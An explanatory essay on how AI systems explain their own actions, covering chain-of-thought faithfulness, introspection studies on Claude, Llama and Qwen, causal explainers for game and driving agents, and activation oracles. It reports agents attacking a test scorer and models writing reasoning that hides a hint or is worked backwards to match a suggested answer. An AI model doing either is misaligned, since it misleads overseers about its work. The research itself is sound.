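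A non-expert who hears only "they wanted to understand the scorer" won't learn why the agents had that goal. A better answer is "They could already produce the answers, but they thought they would be failed for how they got them, so they looked for information about how the test was marked." This answer implies that fewer agents would have attacked if OpenAI had told them the scorer didn't check their methods. Wijk and colleagues couldn't test this on the model behind about 95% of the agents, because they had no access to it, and OpenAI said its own researchers didn't either.

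## Systems that explain themselves

The Hugging Face agents wrote down reasons for joining the attack, and asking an agent is an obvious way to find out why it acted. But people often misreport the causes of their own behaviour, as the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their studies, shoppers picked the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but the shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right. Nobody gave its position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

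Nisbett and Wilson concluded that when people explain a choice, they often rely on a theory about what usually leads to such choices, because they can't observe the process that led to this one. Such an explanation is right when the theory happens to fit the case. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel urge the same caution about language models that seem to know their own states (*Can LLMs Introspect?*, 2026).

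### The case for asking the system

The argument for self-explanation has three premises:

1. The system contains the causes of its action.
2. Those causes also produce its report.
3. The system can put them in words the listener understands.

If all three hold, the report will be true, and the listener can get it without special tools. Anyone can type a follow-up question into a chat window. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how neural networks work internally, describes this accessibility as the main practical advantage of self-explanation.

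The first premise is true of only some causes. A neural network contains the connections and activations that produced its answer, but not its developers' decisions about how to train it. Similarly, the delivery robot doesn't contain the reason for its threshold.

A machine can contain the cause of its action and still give an explanation that doesn't depend on that cause. For example, two delivery robots might both announce why they have stopped. The first looks up which of its checks triggered the stop and reports it. The second always plays the sentence "Something is in my way", because that is what people usually assume about a robot that has stopped. If a technician sets the stored battery level to "low" in an empty corridor, both robots will stop because of that setting, but only the first will mention the battery.

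Language models could easily turn out like the second robot. Barez and colleagues point out that developers train them to produce fluent, knowledgeable text, not accurate reports of their own computations, so a model's explanation may just imitate explanations that people have written.

The third premise is doubtful because most of the numbers in a network don't correspond to any everyday word. In 2026, Anthropic, which develops the language model Claude, reported finding a small set of internal patterns in Claude that play a special role in its processing, each linked to a particular word. Anthropic compared them to the brain activity that people can describe, as opposed to processing they are unaware of. If Claude's reports depend mainly on these patterns, they will miss many of the causes of its answers.

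A system whose report does come from its internal states may have privileged access, meaning information about those states that an outside observer lacks. Whether it has privileged access depends on the observer. The first talking robot has it compared with the nurse, who can't see its memory, but not compared with an engineer who can read its log. Song and colleagues, whose work Singh and colleagues discuss, propose a strict standard under which a model has privileged access only if its report is more reliable than anything an outsider could produce with the same amount of computing or less. Studies have given mixed results on whether models predict their own behaviour better than outsiders do.

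### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a case where a model's report didn't match its computation. Researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small version of Claude, works out 36 + 59 without writing any steps. They broke its activations into parts they could interpret, then traced how these parts influenced one another and the answer.

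They found two parallel paths. One roughly estimates the total, while the other works out the last digit exactly. If the estimate is 92 and the last digit has to be 5, because 6 + 9 is 15, then the answer is 95, the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5.

When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the method children learn at school. *Sabrina Hossenfelder looks at Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2025), a New Savanna blog post about a video on the research, quotes Claude's reply, which begins "I added the ones (6+9=15), carried the 1". The video's presenter compares Claude's real method to free-associating numbers until the right one turns up. This understates the method's precision, since one of the paths computes the last digit exactly, but she is right that the reply describes a different method.

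Claude did work out the last digit from 6 and 9, so that part of the reply is accurate, but the carrying is doubtful. A researcher could test it with an interchange intervention, copying whatever Claude computes from the last digits of 12 + 23, which add up to 5, into the run for 36 + 59. If Claude normally carries, it will now have no 1 to carry, so the tens add up to 8 and the answer should change to 85. If Claude uses the parallel paths, the last digit is still 5 and the estimate is still about 92, so the answer should stay at 95.

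If Anthropic's account is right, the reply is false as a description of Claude's steps. Both methods add the two numbers correctly, so the coarser description "it added the numbers" would be true, but the reply includes a step that Claude didn't take.

The reply would suit a child who asks "How do you get 95?", since the child probably wants a method to copy. The school method also proves that 95 is correct, so the reply justifies the answer but doesn't explain what caused it. The difference matters to someone trying to predict Claude's mistakes. A person who forgets to carry gets 85, but can't make that mistake with 31 + 52, where there is nothing to carry. A system that estimates the sum poorly could answer 85 or 105, and could also get 31 + 52 wrong by ten.

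The second premise fails in the case of Claude's reply. Claude's method is easy to put into words, as in "I estimated the total and worked out the last digit separately." But Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, and had to develop its own internal way of doing sums without such examples. If so, it learned to do sums and to explain them separately.

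Anthropic says that its method captures only a fraction of Claude's computation, even for short prompts, and that its tools may create some of the patterns researchers see. A carrying step could exist in the part the researchers didn't trace. However, the researchers who looked for a carry variable in Llama 3.1 also found none that the model needed.

### Reasoning written before the answer

A chain of thought is a more plausible cause of a language model's answer than an explanation given afterwards. The model computes each new word from all the text so far, so the steps it has already written can affect its answer. But a chain of thought can be unfaithful, either by including steps that didn't affect the answer or by leaving out something that did.

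Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a model's explanation of its answer can leave out a cause. They gave models multiple-choice questions preceded by worked examples in which the correct option was always (A). This made the models more likely to answer (A) on new questions. Their chains of thought never mentioned the pattern and gave other reasons for the answer, much as the shoppers did when explaining their choice of stockings.

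Those models predate the "reasoning models" that developers now train to write long chains of thought. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. These models, too, often didn't mention the hint in their reasoning when it had determined their answer.

Anthropic's tracing work covers the other failure, in which a chain of thought contains steps that played no part in producing the answer. Asked for the square root of 0.64, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that it was using the square root of 64, and the researchers found that step among its activations. Asked for the cosine of a large number, which it couldn't easily calculate, it sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no sign of one.

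When the prompt suggested an answer to the hard problem, Claude sometimes worked backwards, looking for intermediate steps that would lead to that answer. For example, if the last step is to multiply by 5 and the user has suggested 4, the step before it has to give 0.8. A reader would think Claude had calculated the 0.8 and then used it to get 4, when it had chosen 0.8 to match the suggestion. Every line of the working can look correct, so reading it carefully won't reveal the problem, but running the model again without the suggestion might.

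In 2026, Barez and colleagues still listed such invented explanations among the main failures of self-explanation, but they also cited recent evidence that explanations may be more faithful when a task requires reasoning. This makes sense because a model that can't solve a problem in one go has to store its intermediate results somewhere, and it can do so in the text. If the model could have answered immediately, the text may not have contributed to the answer.

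By this standard, the Hugging Face agents' written reasoning is better evidence of their motives than any explanation they might have given afterwards, because their long tasks required planning. But the reasoning could still omit a cause that the agents had no need to write down, such as their training to collaborate.

### Explanations given afterwards

An explanation that a model writes after its answer can't have caused that answer. It can still be true, but the model has to reconstruct the cause and may get it wrong. A model that has memorised an answer can produce a convincing argument for it, and Barez and colleagues note that training models to give helpful responses may encourage this. They also report that a model can give contradictory explanations when someone rephrases the question, and that models may tend to confirm whatever the question suggests. A nurse who asks "Did you stop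 because of the walls?" may therefore get a yes whatever the cause was. "Why did you stop?" is safer because it doesn't suggest an answer.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, measured how accurately an ordinary model answers questions about a particular cause. They gave the language model Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as "Hint: The answer is B", and asked how its answer would change without the hint. Qwen predicted a change only 8.6% of the time. It correctly predicted its answer in 96.4% of cases where the hint had made no difference, but in only 10.3% of cases where it had. Qwen was therefore least accurate when the hint passed the but-for test and was a cause worth reporting.

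### Training a model to describe itself

Li and colleagues then tried to fix this with fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new examples. Their paper, which first appeared in November 2025, covers three kinds of explanation:

| Kind of explanation | What the model has to answer | How the researchers found the true answer |
|---|---|---|
| Feature description | What kind of text activates this direction in the activations? | They used existing labels, which came from an automated analysis of text that activates the direction |
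| Activation patching | How would the output change if a state from another run replaced this one? | They made the swap and recorded the output |
| Input ablation | How would the answer change without the hint? | They removed the hint and ran the model again |

A good feature description for a direction that is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" would be "city names". Activation patching is a form of interchange intervention. For example, a researcher might copy a state from a run on "Rome is the capital of" into a run on "Paris is the capital of" to see whether the output changes from France to Italy.

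In each experiment, the model that the researchers wanted to explain stayed fixed. They fine-tuned a copy of it to give the explanations, and fine-tuned a different model on the same task for comparison. If models have privileged access, the copy should do better. The scores below are out of 100. For the last two kinds of explanation, they measure how often the explainer was right about both whether the output would change and what it would be.

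| Task | Model explained | Fine-tuned copy | Fine-tuned other model | No fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature description | Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2 | 70.3 | 40.1 |
| Activation patching | Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 54.1 | 5.0 |
| Activation patching | Llama 3.1 8B | 48.6 | 41.7 | 3.2 |
| Input ablation | Qwen3-8B | 83.4 | 58.1 | 8.9 |
| Input ablation | Llama 3.1 8B | 63.8 | 56.7 | 8.1 |

The copy scored 6 to 25 points higher in every comparison. It also learned faster. After training on 0.8% of the feature-description examples, Llama reached 71% of its final score at describing its own features, while Qwen reached 35% of its final score at describing Llama's. But fine-tuning made a much bigger difference than using a copy. On activation patching, a different model scored 54.1 at explaining Qwen after fine-tuning, while Qwen scored 5.0 at explaining itself without fine-tuning.

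The feature scores are the least certain, because the labels used as correct answers were sometimes wrong. A person checked 100 descriptions that an automated judge had given the lowest score. The low score was due to a clear mistake by the explainer in only about 27% of cases, and to a poor label in 43.5%. One label was "technical terms and phrases related to computational or algorithmic processes", although the direction was active on phrases like "rather than". The explainer had correctly described the direction as marking comparisons and contrasts. The other two tasks don't have this problem, because their correct answers come from interventions on the model.

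Two results weaken the case that a model has special knowledge of itself. Llama 3 8B, an earlier model with the same design and very similar training, scored 77.0 at describing the features of Llama 3.1 8B, not significantly different from the 76.2 scored by a copy of Llama 3.1 8B. In a further test on Gemma 2 9B, a version tuned to follow instructions described the original's features better than a copy of the original did, by 57.1 to 43.5. Li and colleagues conclude that an explainer does better the more its activations resemble those of the model it explains.

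Second, the question itself contained much of the information. In one version of the activation patching task, the explainer did not receive the internal state that the researchers swapped in. Qwen still scored 59.9 at explaining itself, compared with 64.0 when it had the state.

These experiments also differ from a user asking a chatbot about itself, because the fine-tuned copy describes the original model, and fine-tuning has changed the copy's own outputs. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't self-explanation in the strictest sense.

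Plunkett and colleagues studied how much each consideration counted in a decision, which is closer to what a non-expert would ask. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, learned to choose products such as flats and refrigerators for 100 imaginary people. Each person's choices depended on five attributes, such as price or size, which the researchers had weighted at random. The training data contained thousands of example choices but not the weights. Singh and colleagues describe the experiment in detail.

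When the researchers asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute, the reports correlated with the weights that drove their choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. The original versions of the models, which hadn't learned these preferences, scored 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about what people want can't explain the result. Further training on examples of accurate reports raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75 for kinds of choice that this training hadn't covered. The training also improved the models' reports about preferences the researchers hadn't given them.

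These models made their reports in separate conversations from their choices, so they couldn't have worked out the weights by rereading what they had chosen. But they may have stored facts about their preferences during training and recalled them. If so, the reports describe what usually drives a model's choices and could be wrong about an unusual choice.

### Whether the reports show introspection

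Singh and colleagues set out two conditions a test must meet for success to count as evidence of introspection. The first, privileged access, means that nobody should be able to pass the test using only the model's input. The second, "second-order computation", means that the report has to come from an internal state that represents something about another internal state, such as "my answer was a guess".

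They applied the first condition to a type of experiment in which models predict labels based on their own activations. Ji-An and colleagues had given Llama 3.1 8B short descriptions of actions, such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried". They gave each description one of two labels, depending on where the model's activations fell along a certain direction. After seeing some labelled examples, the model could predict the labels of new descriptions. Ji-An and colleagues took this as evidence that it could monitor its activations.

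The model might instead have been judging the descriptions, since the direction separated acceptable actions from wrong ones. Singh and colleagues repeated the experiment with a direction based on randomly shuffled labels. This was still a real direction in the model's activations but no longer matched any obvious difference in meaning. The model's accuracy fell to roughly what it would get by always choosing the more common label.

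A robot that announces "My readings are high" in narrow corridors poses the same problem. It could be checking its sensors or using a map of the hospital. To find out which, someone would have to break the usual link between narrow corridors and high readings, for example by covering a sensor.

Singh and colleagues also trained simple classifiers that could see only the input, in the form of the numbers that represent each word before the network processes it. In another version of Ji-An's experiment, these classifiers matched or beat the model. They did the same in an experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, where the prompt contradicted something the model knew, for example by claiming that the capital of France is Rome. The model had to predict how strongly its activations favoured the true answer and the false one, with three possible levels for each. The classifiers saw only a pair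 of names, such as "France" and "Rome":

| Model | Prediction about | Model's accuracy | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | True answer | 46% | 50% |
| Llama 3 70B | False answer | 54% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 27B | True answer | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 27B | False answer | 42% | 50% |

The classifiers had no access to the model's internal states, so a model doesn't need such access to do this well. These experiments therefore can't show that the models had it, though they may have.

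A different kind of experiment meets the first condition by design. Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025) describes how Jack Lindsey added a pattern representing a concept directly to Claude's activations and asked whether it detected an injected "thought". The prompt didn't reveal which trials had an injection. Claude sometimes reported the injections correctly and rarely reported one that hadn't happened.

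Singh and colleagues object that "someone changed my activations" and "something is unusual" were true on exactly the same trials, so a model that could detect only that something was unusual would have scored just as well. They added a third condition, "gaslight", in which the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with a concept but nobody changes its activations. They couldn't test the version of Claude that Lindsey used, so they tested openly available models.

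Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's result when the only options were "injection" and "no injection", but they also reported injections on many gaslight trials. When the researchers added "manipulated prompt" as an option, Llama performed near chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen mostly chose "no intervention". Gemma 3 27B also largely reproduced the original result but failed with three options.

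These failures don't show that the models can't introspect. Singh and colleagues point out that a system could monitor the content of its states without knowing where that content came from. They also think models could probably learn to tell the two kinds of manipulation apart. In a study by other researchers, a fine-tuned model detected 95.5% of injections with no false alarms.

Even perfect detection wouldn't meet Singh and colleagues' second condition. Suppose a program prints "My activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. It might be right every time, but nothing inside it would represent the activations as its own. They say better evidence would be a state that the model also uses for other purposes, such as setting how confident its answers sound.

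They also offer an explanation for Li and colleagues' results. A copy of a model already works with the same kind of activations as the original, while a different model has to learn to translate them. The copy's advantage would then come from how the networks are built and wouldn't require a special ability to look inward. The results for Llama 3 and Gemma support this reading. But Li and colleagues' main hypothesis was only that a model can learn to explain itself more accurately than other models can, and their scores can support that even if no introspection is involved.

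### Useful reports without introspection

Someone who wants to know why a machine acted can reply that the second condition doesn't matter, because they need only a reliable connection between the cause and the report, however simple it is. The first talking robot only looks up which check triggered the stop and plays a matching sentence, and MYCIN only printed rules from its record of the run. Neither represents itself in the sense that Singh and colleagues require, yet both give true causes. The program that reports altered activations would also help an engineer who needed to know about them.

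Privileged access matters more, although a report can be true without it. If the input alone is enough to produce the report, an outsider could have produced it, and the system's report deserves no more weight than the outsider's. Such a report is also likely to be wrong when the usual explanation doesn't apply. This is a serious weakness in practice because people tend to ask for explanations when a machine has surprised them. "Something is in my way" may be right at most of the second robot's stops, but it is wrong when the robot stops in an empty corridor because its battery is low, which is when the nurse is most likely to ask.

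Barez and colleagues recommend treating self-explanations as hypotheses to test with other methods. They consider these explanations especially weak evidence that something, such as a hidden objective, is absent. For example, in its untrained answers about hints, Qwen nearly always predicted that removing the hint would change nothing, so a listener could learn almost nothing from that prediction about a particular question.

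## Interpreters that model the system's behaviour from outside

If a system's account of its own action is only a hypothesis, a separate program can also form hypotheses, based on the system's behaviour and the situations in which it occurs. Such an interpreter doesn't need the system's activations or its cooperation. But a "why" question is partly about something that didn't happen. To explain why the delivery robot stopped rather than drove on, the interpreter has to work out when it would have driven on, which a record of the trip doesn't show.

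### A causal graph of a strategy game

Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, filled this gap with a model of how actions change the world. They wanted to explain a program that had learned by trial and error to play a simplified version of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build bases and armies and attack each other. The program's four actions were building a supply depot, building a barracks, training a marine, and attacking.

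Their "action influence model" is a structural causal model in which each arrow carries an action. The number of workers affects the number of supply depots only when the program builds a depot, and the depots and barracks affect the size of the army only when it trains a marine. A variable therefore has a separate equation for each action that can change it. The arrows form chains that end in whatever earns the program a reward:

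build a depot → supply depots → army units → enemy units and buildings destroyed

The researchers drew the arrows by hand. A computer then learned the equations from records of play, each containing a situation, the action taken and the next situation. It used each record to adjust only the equations for that action. Madumal and colleagues argue that deciding which way the arrows point is much easier than modelling the whole game, and that people can test those decisions against the data.

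The interpreter answers "Why did you do that?" by following the arrows from the action to the rewards. A long chain could overwhelm the listener, so the interpreter keeps only the variable that the action changes directly, the variable just before the reward, and the reward itself. The depot's chain is so short that the interpreter keeps all of it.

Suppose the program builds a supply depot and a viewer asks, "Why not build barracks?" The program has 12 workers, 1 supply depot, 2 barracks and 22 army units, and it has destroyed 10 enemy units and 7 buildings. The interpreter uses its equations to find the situation in which barracks would have been the best choice, which is identical except that it has 3 supply depots. The interpreter keeps only the difference, 1 depot as opposed to 3, and adds the rewards at the end of the chain. A template turns this into a sentence: building a supply depot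 is more desirable, to have more supply depots, because the goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

The sentence omits the two numbers, which would most help a viewer predict what the program will do. A viewer who read "It has one supply depot, and barracks become the better choice at three" would know what to watch for.

### Whether people could predict the program

Madumal and colleagues tested the explanations on 120 people recruited online and split into four equal groups. Everyone learned to recognise the program's actions and watched five short clips of a game. Three groups could ask why the program had or hadn't taken an action, and saw part of a graph alongside the answer. One of these groups got the abstract causal explanations described above, another got a detailed version that included smaller individual actions, and the third was told only which variables an action was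 likely to increase.

Everyone then watched eight new clips and chose what the program would do next. A correct choice earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1, and a wrong choice earned nothing.

| Explanation | Mean score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Abstract causal | 10.90 |
| Detailed causal | 10.20 |
| Relevant variables | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

Answering "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, so people without explanations did barely better than that. The abstract group predicted about 5.5 of the 8 clips correctly, and the group without explanations about 4.2.

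The abstract explanations did significantly better than relevant variables (p = 0.034) and than no explanation (p = 0.006). The detailed ones did not differ significantly from the abstract ones (p = 0.735) or from no explanation (p = 0.097), so it is unclear from this study whether the extra detail did any harm. Trust didn't rise significantly. Madumal and colleagues suggest that people may need more time with the program, or that it may not have been a trustworthy player.

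### A good move and the reason for it

The improved predictions don't prove that the explanations gave the program's reasons. The graphs also taught people how the game works, and someone who knows that depots and barracks lead to a bigger army can often guess what a competent player will do.

A follow-up paper, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), states that the equations describe the game rather than the program playing it, so they show why an action would be a good idea but not why the program chose it.

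The gap becomes obvious if we replace the player with another program that builds a supply depot every minute, whatever is happening in the game. The equations still describe the same game, so a viewer who asks "Why not build barracks?" gets the same answer about needing more depots. That answer is false for this program, which would have built the depot even if it already had three. The answer is a justification, like telling the nurse that it is safer to stop in tight spaces.

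The researchers' test of their model has the same weakness. They assumed the program would try to follow the best strategy, so they chose the action whose equation gave the biggest predicted change as its likely next action. These predictions were right 94.7% of the time in StarCraft II, but at most 56.9% of the time for a simulated two-legged walker.

*Distal Explanations* therefore adds a model of the program that plays the game. The model is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the situation that ends in an action, and a computer fits it to records of what the program did. In one example, the program has 3 barracks and builds a supply depot. According to the tree, it would have built another barracks if it had 2 or fewer. This answer is about the program's behaviour, and an investigator could test it by starting the program in a game with 2 barracks.

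The trees predicted the next action better than the equations in all six test environments, with 97.4% accuracy in StarCraft II and 68.0% for the walker. But even a tree that predicts every action could give the wrong reasons for them. If the program always has a large army by the time it has 3 barracks, a tree that tests the number of barracks will predict the program's actions even if the program responds only to the size of its army.

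The follow-up also tested both kinds of explanation on 90 people in three scenarios built with StarCraft II. The table gives the share of correct answers:

| Scenario | No explanation | Action influence model | Distal explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting an enemy | 38% | 53% | 60% |
| Rescuing a missing unit | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Building together with the participant | 46% | 50% | 81% |

The action influence explanations did significantly better than no explanation only in the fighting scenario, and in a second statistical test that result fell just short of significance (p = 0.056). The distal explanations did better than no explanation in all three scenarios. But they also name a later action that the current one makes possible (training marines, for example, makes an attack possible), so the study can't show how much of the improvement came from the tree.

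### Going back and running it again

A hand-drawn graph is harder to produce for traffic. Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* that including every factor while keeping the graph readable is difficult, and that someone may have to redo it whenever the situation changes. Instead of a graph, their method, CEMA, needs a program that can simulate how the traffic might develop from any given moment.

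CEMA first goes back to a moment before the action. It then simulates many ways in which events could have unfolded from there and records whether the vehicle took the action in each. Finally, it looks for whatever distinguishes the simulations with the action from those without it. For causes in the surroundings, it measures how strongly the action goes along with what other vehicles do. For the vehicle's purpose, it compares rewards:

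effect = average reward with the action − average reward without it

In the paper's example, a car cuts in front of an autonomous vehicle and slows down, and the vehicle changes lanes. When a passenger asks why, CEMA answers that the vehicle did so to reach the destination sooner. It would cite the time saved if, hypothetically, the journey took 40 seconds on average when the vehicle changed lanes and 46 when it didn't, while comfort was the same. When asked why changing lanes was faster, CEMA cites the slower car ahead.

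This approach can avoid the problem with the StarCraft equations. If the simulator runs the vehicle's real planner, the results depend on how this vehicle makes decisions. Simulations of a vehicle that changed lanes every minute would show it doing so whether or not anyone cut in. But CEMA ranks causes by correlation, so it could mistake the brake lights of the car in front for a cause, just as someone could mistake the delivery robot's warning lamp for one. Simulating the car in front slowing down with broken brake lights would show whether the planner responds to the lights.

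Participants in a user study rated CEMA's explanations at least as highly as explanations written by other people, and reading CEMA's explanations increased their trust in autonomous vehicles. The causes CEMA selected also agreed with experts' explanations, even in heavy traffic.

Comparing outcomes is more likely to identify the wrong cause when nobody reruns the decision. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) considers a vehicle that took road A. If another route would have taken longer, the framework infers that the vehicle chose road A to save time. But the other route might also be steeper or have a toll. To find out which difference mattered, someone would have to make the other route just as fast in a simulation and see whether the vehicle still took road A.

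### A language model that tests its explanations

AXIS, a later method from the same group, leaves the choice of tests to a language model. Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, gave the model a written description of the road and of what each vehicle had done, along with a user's question. The model can then send four kinds of query to a driving simulator:

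| Query | What the simulator does |
|---|---|
| ADD | Adds a vehicle with a given starting point and destination |
| REMOVE | Runs the scene without a given vehicle |
| WHATIF | Makes a vehicle carry out a given manoeuvre at a given time |
| WHAT | Reports what a vehicle was doing at a given time |

The simulator returns its result as text, and the model writes a provisional explanation before choosing its next query. The model can stop once it has enough information and must stop after ten rounds. It then writes a final explanation. It used about five rounds on average.

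In one scenario, a car cuts in from the left lane and brakes to take an exit on the right, and the autonomous vehicle moves left. The language model DeepSeek-R1 explained that the vehicle moved left only to avoid the other car. It cited two tests in which the vehicle stayed in its lane, one where the simulator prevented the other car's manoeuvre and one where it removed that car. These but-for tests are good evidence that the other car caused the lane change.

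Simulations that remove the other car are weaker evidence about the vehicle's purpose. According to the experts' description, the vehicle changed lanes because the other car would have slowed it down. Removing that car removes both the delay and any danger of a collision, so it can't show which mattered. Simulating a slow car far ahead, which would cause a delay but little danger, would help to separate the two.

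A WHATIF query provides different evidence depending on which vehicle it changes. Changing another car's manoeuvre makes the autonomous vehicle's planner decide again, so the result is evidence of what caused its decision. Forcing the autonomous vehicle to stay in its lane shows only what changing lanes achieved. That is relevant to the cause here because the planner chooses by comparing possible outcomes, but it might be irrelevant for a vehicle that had learned a fixed habit.

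### How well AXIS did

Gyevnár and colleagues used ten scenarios with up to five vehicles. In five, everyone drove sensibly; in two, another driver behaved irrationally; and in three, a vehicle was hidden from view. In one of the hidden-vehicle scenarios, a building hid an oncoming car, and the autonomous vehicle gave way because it detected another car stopping. The scenarios had 22 questions in total, such as "Why did vehicle 0 not stop?"

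Five language models wrote explanations with and without the simulator: GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3.3 70B and an OpenAI reasoning model listed as o1 in one part of the paper and as o4-mini in its results. Another language model, Claude 3.5, graded every explanation. It scored each one's correctness from 1 to 5 by comparing it with the experts' description. It also used each explanation to predict the vehicle's goal and next manoeuvre, choosing from four options each time.

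| Model | Correctness, without → with AXIS | Goal predicted | Next manoeuvre predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

Correctness rose for all five models, and goal prediction improved for four. Predictions of the next manoeuvre got worse for three, though only by one to three questions out of 22. With no explanation, Claude correctly predicted 56% of the goals and 53% of the manoeuvres, so most of the explanations written without the simulator gave it little or no help. Those written by Llama made Claude's predictions of the next manoeuvre much worse.

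The comparison favours AXIS, because its scores come from the round that Claude rated most highly, while the models without the simulator had a single attempt. In real use, nobody would know which round was best, since judging correctness requires the experts' answer. Averaging the paper's scores over all the rounds removes this advantage. The gain in correctness then disappears for DeepSeek-R1 (3.66 with AXIS, 3.73 without) and nearly disappears for Llama (3.17 with, 3.14 without), while the other three models keep gains of about 0.2 to 0.7. This average may understate the benefit of AXIS, because it includes early rounds in which the model had run only one or two tests.

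The grading had other problems. Claude often marked explanations down for leaving out exact times and distances, which Gyevnár and colleagues think people might find superfluous. One of the experts' descriptions mistakenly has the vehicle moving left instead of right. The researchers plan a study with people. So far, the results show that simulation can help a language model write explanations that another language model rates as more accurate, but they provide little evidence about whether a passenger would understand the vehicle better.

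The models also made poor use of some tests. In round seven, for example, Llama often removed a vehicle it hadn't yet tested and then based its explanation on that result alone.

### Explainer modules in robots

Robots could have a similar interpreter built in. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) proposes a separate "Explainer" for robots controlled by a belief-desire-intention program. The Explainer receives all the robot's sensor data and every decision the program makes. It can also request a "dry-run", in which the program evaluates an instruction without carrying it out.

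Their example is a rover that measures radiation in a nuclear waste store. If it turns away from waypoint B and goes to waypoint C, the Explainer can look up the reason, an obstacle that the sensors reported on the way to B. But an inspector might ask, "Why can't you go to waypoint X?" when the rover has never tried. The Explainer then sends the program the instruction to go there. The program finds it can't carry out the plan, and the Explainer reports that X is closer to a storage drum than the rules allow.

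The program that controls the rover also does the dry run, so the answer gives a rule the rover follows, not just a reason why staying away is sensible. The inspector can check a safety rule without putting the rover near a drum. Luckcuck and colleagues had not built the system, and they note that the control program would probably need modifying to allow dry runs.

*HEXAR* (Love, Gebellí and colleagues, 2026) presents an explainer for TIAGo, a home-assistance robot. People ask general questions, such as why the robot didn't go to the kitchen, without knowing which of its parts was responsible. HEXAR therefore has five specialised explainers and a selector that chooses between them. The navigation explainer uses a language model to read the robot's logs. The explainer for the robot's requests for help builds a causal model and identifies what would have had to be different for the robot to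 succeed. A third explains pizza recommendations by ranking the ingredients that influenced them most.

The selector first checks whether the latest plan was invalid or one of its steps failed, and if so calls the explainer for that part. Otherwise, a language model picks the explainer that best fits the question. The researchers tested HEXAR on 180 combinations of situation and question. It identified the true cause significantly more often than the comparison systems, which included a single language model. It was also faster and made fewer false statements.

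The selector's rule is to explain the part that failed, which is not always the right part to explain. If the planner sends the robot to the wrong room and the door is locked, the rule selects navigation, although the planner's mistake is the more useful explanation. HEXAR can also use only the information that the robot's parts already report, so its answer will leave out any cause that no part records.

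*Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (Marfil, Bustos and Bandera, 2026) lists nine typical approaches to explaining a robot's decisions. It classes only three as able to answer counterfactual questions about what would have happened if the robot had acted differently. The other six explain decisions from the robot's current plan and what it knows. The paper also describes using simulators to recreate a situation in which a robot misperceived something, so that the robot can look for the cause.

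Running a decision again only helps if the explainer starts from the state the machine was in when it made the decision. Suppose the nurse asks about the delivery robot's stop an hour later, when its battery has run low. In a dry run from its current state, the robot would stop whatever the readings were, and the explainer would wrongly identify the low battery as the cause. The explainer needs the readings and the battery level from the moment of the stop.

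With that record, the interpreter could change one reading at a time and find exactly which changes would have made the robot drive on, much as researchers can edit a language model's prompt and run the model again. It still couldn't determine whether the robot adds up its readings or looks up each pair in a table.

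## Interpreters that read a neural network's internal states

An engineer can find the total of the two readings inside the delivery robot because a programmer named it, but the numbers a neural network computes internally, called activations, have no names. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a long list of activations for every token, which is a word or part of a word. In recent years, researchers have trained other language models to take these lists as input and describe them in ordinary sentences.

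### Asking questions about activations

*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) trained models to answer any question about another model's activations. Earlier models of this kind handled only narrow questions, such as what a chatbot had inferred about its user. An activation oracle starts as a copy of the model it will explain, called the target model, and learns to read activations through fine-tuning.

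A typical question to an oracle is "Layer 18: ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?" Each question mark before the question itself is a placeholder for one activation from layer 18 of the target. When the oracle has processed its prompt as far as its second layer, the software changes its activation at each placeholder:

new activation = h + |h| × v / |v|

Here h is the oracle's activation, v is the target's, and the bars stand for the length of a list of numbers (the square root of the sum of their squares). The formula rescales v to the same length as h before adding it. For example, if v is (3, 4), its length is 5, so if h has a length of 10, the software adds (6, 8). The oracle doesn't receive the text that the target was processing.

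Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples of three kinds:

| Task | Source of the activations | What the oracle has to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about instructions | A conversation in which the target had been told how to behave, for example like a pirate | The answer to a question such as "What is the assistant's tone?" |
| Classification | A text such as a film review | "Yes" or "no" to a question such as whether the review is positive |
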